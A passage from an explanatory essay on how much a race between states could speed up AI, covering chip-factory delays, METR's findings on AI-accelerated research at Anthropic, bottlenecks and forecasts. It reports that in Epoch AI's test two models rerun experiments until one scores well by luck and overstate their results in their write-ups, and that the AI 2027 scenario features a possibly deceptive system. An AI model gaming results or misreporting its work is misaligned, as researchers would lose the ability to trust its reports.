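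Fear of a rival could lead a government to remove some of the delay, since it doesn't need to wait for profits and can approve permits before the money is ready. Determined builders can also work much faster than usual. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. But Epoch AI doubts that such haste can prevent a slowdown, and money can't do much to shorten the time a new chip factory takes.

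If the slowdown comes, a state's help will save more time. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold boost saves 2.9 years. But the state would face the same construction delays as everyone else. If the United States decided in January 2027 to build a chip factory, the factory would produce little before 2031. If transformative AI is only two or three years away, governments can speed it up mainly by moving chips that already exist or are on order, and most of what they build in response to a rival will come too late.

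### AI that does AI research

AI systems could shorten the wait by doing AI research themselves. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing staff. Their main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

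METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR preferred this explanation because new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it had lasted so long.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a "roadmap" to go faster. If the redacted methods work, keeping them secret slows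 other developers, and companies have reason to do this even when no foreign state is involved.

The index also covers tasks that are easy to score, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look steeper. METR allowed for these doubts by giving a range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress that was still 1.63 times the old rate.

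Other companies report much smaller effects. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year on a similar index since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17 per cent faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute, and the laboratory attributed one unusually good model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The effect may have grown since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have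 been using a looser standard.

### What AI researchers can and cannot hand over

Individual researchers feel much larger gains than their companies can measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code as before, but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

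Bottlenecks can explain much of the difference. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* points out that when one stage of a project becomes four times faster, the project speeds up only until the next-slowest stage limits it. Suppose researchers spend half their time on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on work it can't help with. A 12-month project would then take six and a half months, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

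The most detailed figures on which work AI can take over come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents were good at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and poor at writing the code that runs finished models (25 per cent). Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers still attributed nearly all the main ideas behind two recent models to people, although some said they had developed ideas for the newer one with an AI assistant.

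In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months. The agents were worth about as much to these teams as an extra 43 per cent of compute (1 / 0.7 = 1.43). By the formula, that equals three to five months of growth. The conversion is rough because the researchers were answering a hypothetical question.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's second November report, found that the length of tasks public models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. METR measured this mostly on software tasks with answers a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to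 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because agents rarely have to save resources, avoid serious mistakes or work with others.

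Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's internal data refute forecasts based on METR's graph. The gap in level is certainly large, since agents doing real work at OpenAI fail slightly more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, far short of 27 hours. The case that progress is slower in real work is weaker. OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than they did on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend predicts almost a fourfold increase over that period.

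Epoch AI tested whether AI can complete a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After they corrected for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one run scored well by luck, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

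The paper was probably in the training data of newer models, which scored higher but still did not match it. This suggests they lack skill in both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. But the test covers a single technique, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly.

Cost is another limit. In July 2026 METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made much faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent improvement in speed. The best AI models were cheaper than people only for projects of up to about $3,300, and with larger budgets people got more for the money.

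### Whether feedback multiplies a head start

If the pace of research depends only on how capable AI already is, a race that brings AI to a certain level one year early brings the Singularity only one year closer. The same steps still follow at the same intervals, so the time saved doesn't grow, even if better AI speeds up research. The leader's advantage over its rivals may grow, however.

The head start would shrink if later steps had to wait for something with a fixed date, such as the opening of a chip factory in 2030. It would grow if rivalry kept adding resources. If five years of work remained and rivalry made all of it 25 per cent faster, it would take four years. But if feedback from AI had already cut the remaining work to two years, the same speed-up would save less than five months.

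Rivalry would matter more if it determined whether the feedback became strong enough to sustain itself. Thorstad objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion partly because good ideas become harder to find and research has bottlenecks that more intelligence doesn't remove. Suppose each advance in AI doubles the speed of research. If each advance takes twice as much research as the last, it takes just as long, and progress doesn't accelerate. If each takes only 1.5 times as much, an advance that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 9 months and another that takes just under 7. If each takes three times as much, each advance takes 50% longer than the one before.

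Anthropic's figures suggest that research has sped up faster than it has become harder, at least at one company over about a year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Extra chips from a government could relieve a shortage of compute for experiments, but would help less with a shortage of good judgment, where the models did worst.

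### Role-play exercises and scenarios

Some researchers study races by having people act them out. In Intelligence Rising, a game first developed at Cambridge, players represent governments and AI companies and choose policies and research over several rounds. Facilitators who had run 43 games reported in 2024 that races tended to be destabilising and that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep. In RAND's exercises on AGI, participants play senior American officials responding to a crisis that the organisers wrote in advance.

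Tabletop exercises can reveal a misunderstanding or a choice that planners had missed. They can't measure how much a race speeds up progress, because the designers decide in advance how much research each advance takes. The players also know that the game is about a race. Officials who have an hour to respond to a fictional Chinese breakthrough, and don't have to pay for a data centre or face voters, may escalate more readily than a real government would.

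The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published in April 2025. The writers extended trends in compute and AI abilities, ran role-play exercises, got comments from experts, and repeatedly asked what would plausibly happen next. In the story, a leading American company uses AI to speed up its research. China gathers its chips in one place and steals one of the company's models. American officials then have to decide whether to continue with a system that may be deceiving them, while China is only months behind.

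In one of the scenario's two endings, the Americans keep racing and have superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the other, they slow down to build a safer system and still have it in 2028. Racing therefore affects who survives in the scenario far more than when superintelligence arrives. But the writers chose these dates to make a consistent story, and each step depends on the ones before it. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 per cent.

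Some of the scenario's technical predictions have held up well. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's finding of a doubled pace puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. This supports the scenario's account of AI doing research but not its account of China, because Anthropic sped up without a national project, and Beijing has made no visible move to gather its chips as it does in the scenario.

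### Forecasts of when, with and without a rival

Most forecasters give a single date or probability for the world they expect, which includes rivalry. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and adds that an agreement among companies or governments to limit progress would lengthen these timelines. Neither forecast includes a second date for a world without rivalry, so neither shows how much time a race saves.

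Forecasters could be asked for one date assuming an agreement to pause and another assuming none, but the difference would not necessarily be the effect of rivalry. Governments are most likely to agree on a pause when AI looks alarmingly capable, so forecasters might give an earlier date for a world with an agreement simply because AI would have to be further along for governments to reach one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study of a different conditional question, what would happen if AI research sped up.

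Forecasts have also been unstable. One forecaster predicted early in 2026 that the best model would manage software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, which made the prediction look far too cautious. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Opinions about superintelligence have moved much further. Mother Jones reports that many in the AI safety community used to expect their worst fears to come true in about a decade and now expect this within a few years, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. Forecasts that can change by several years because of one redacted report are too unstable to show whether rivalry between states has moved the date by one or two.
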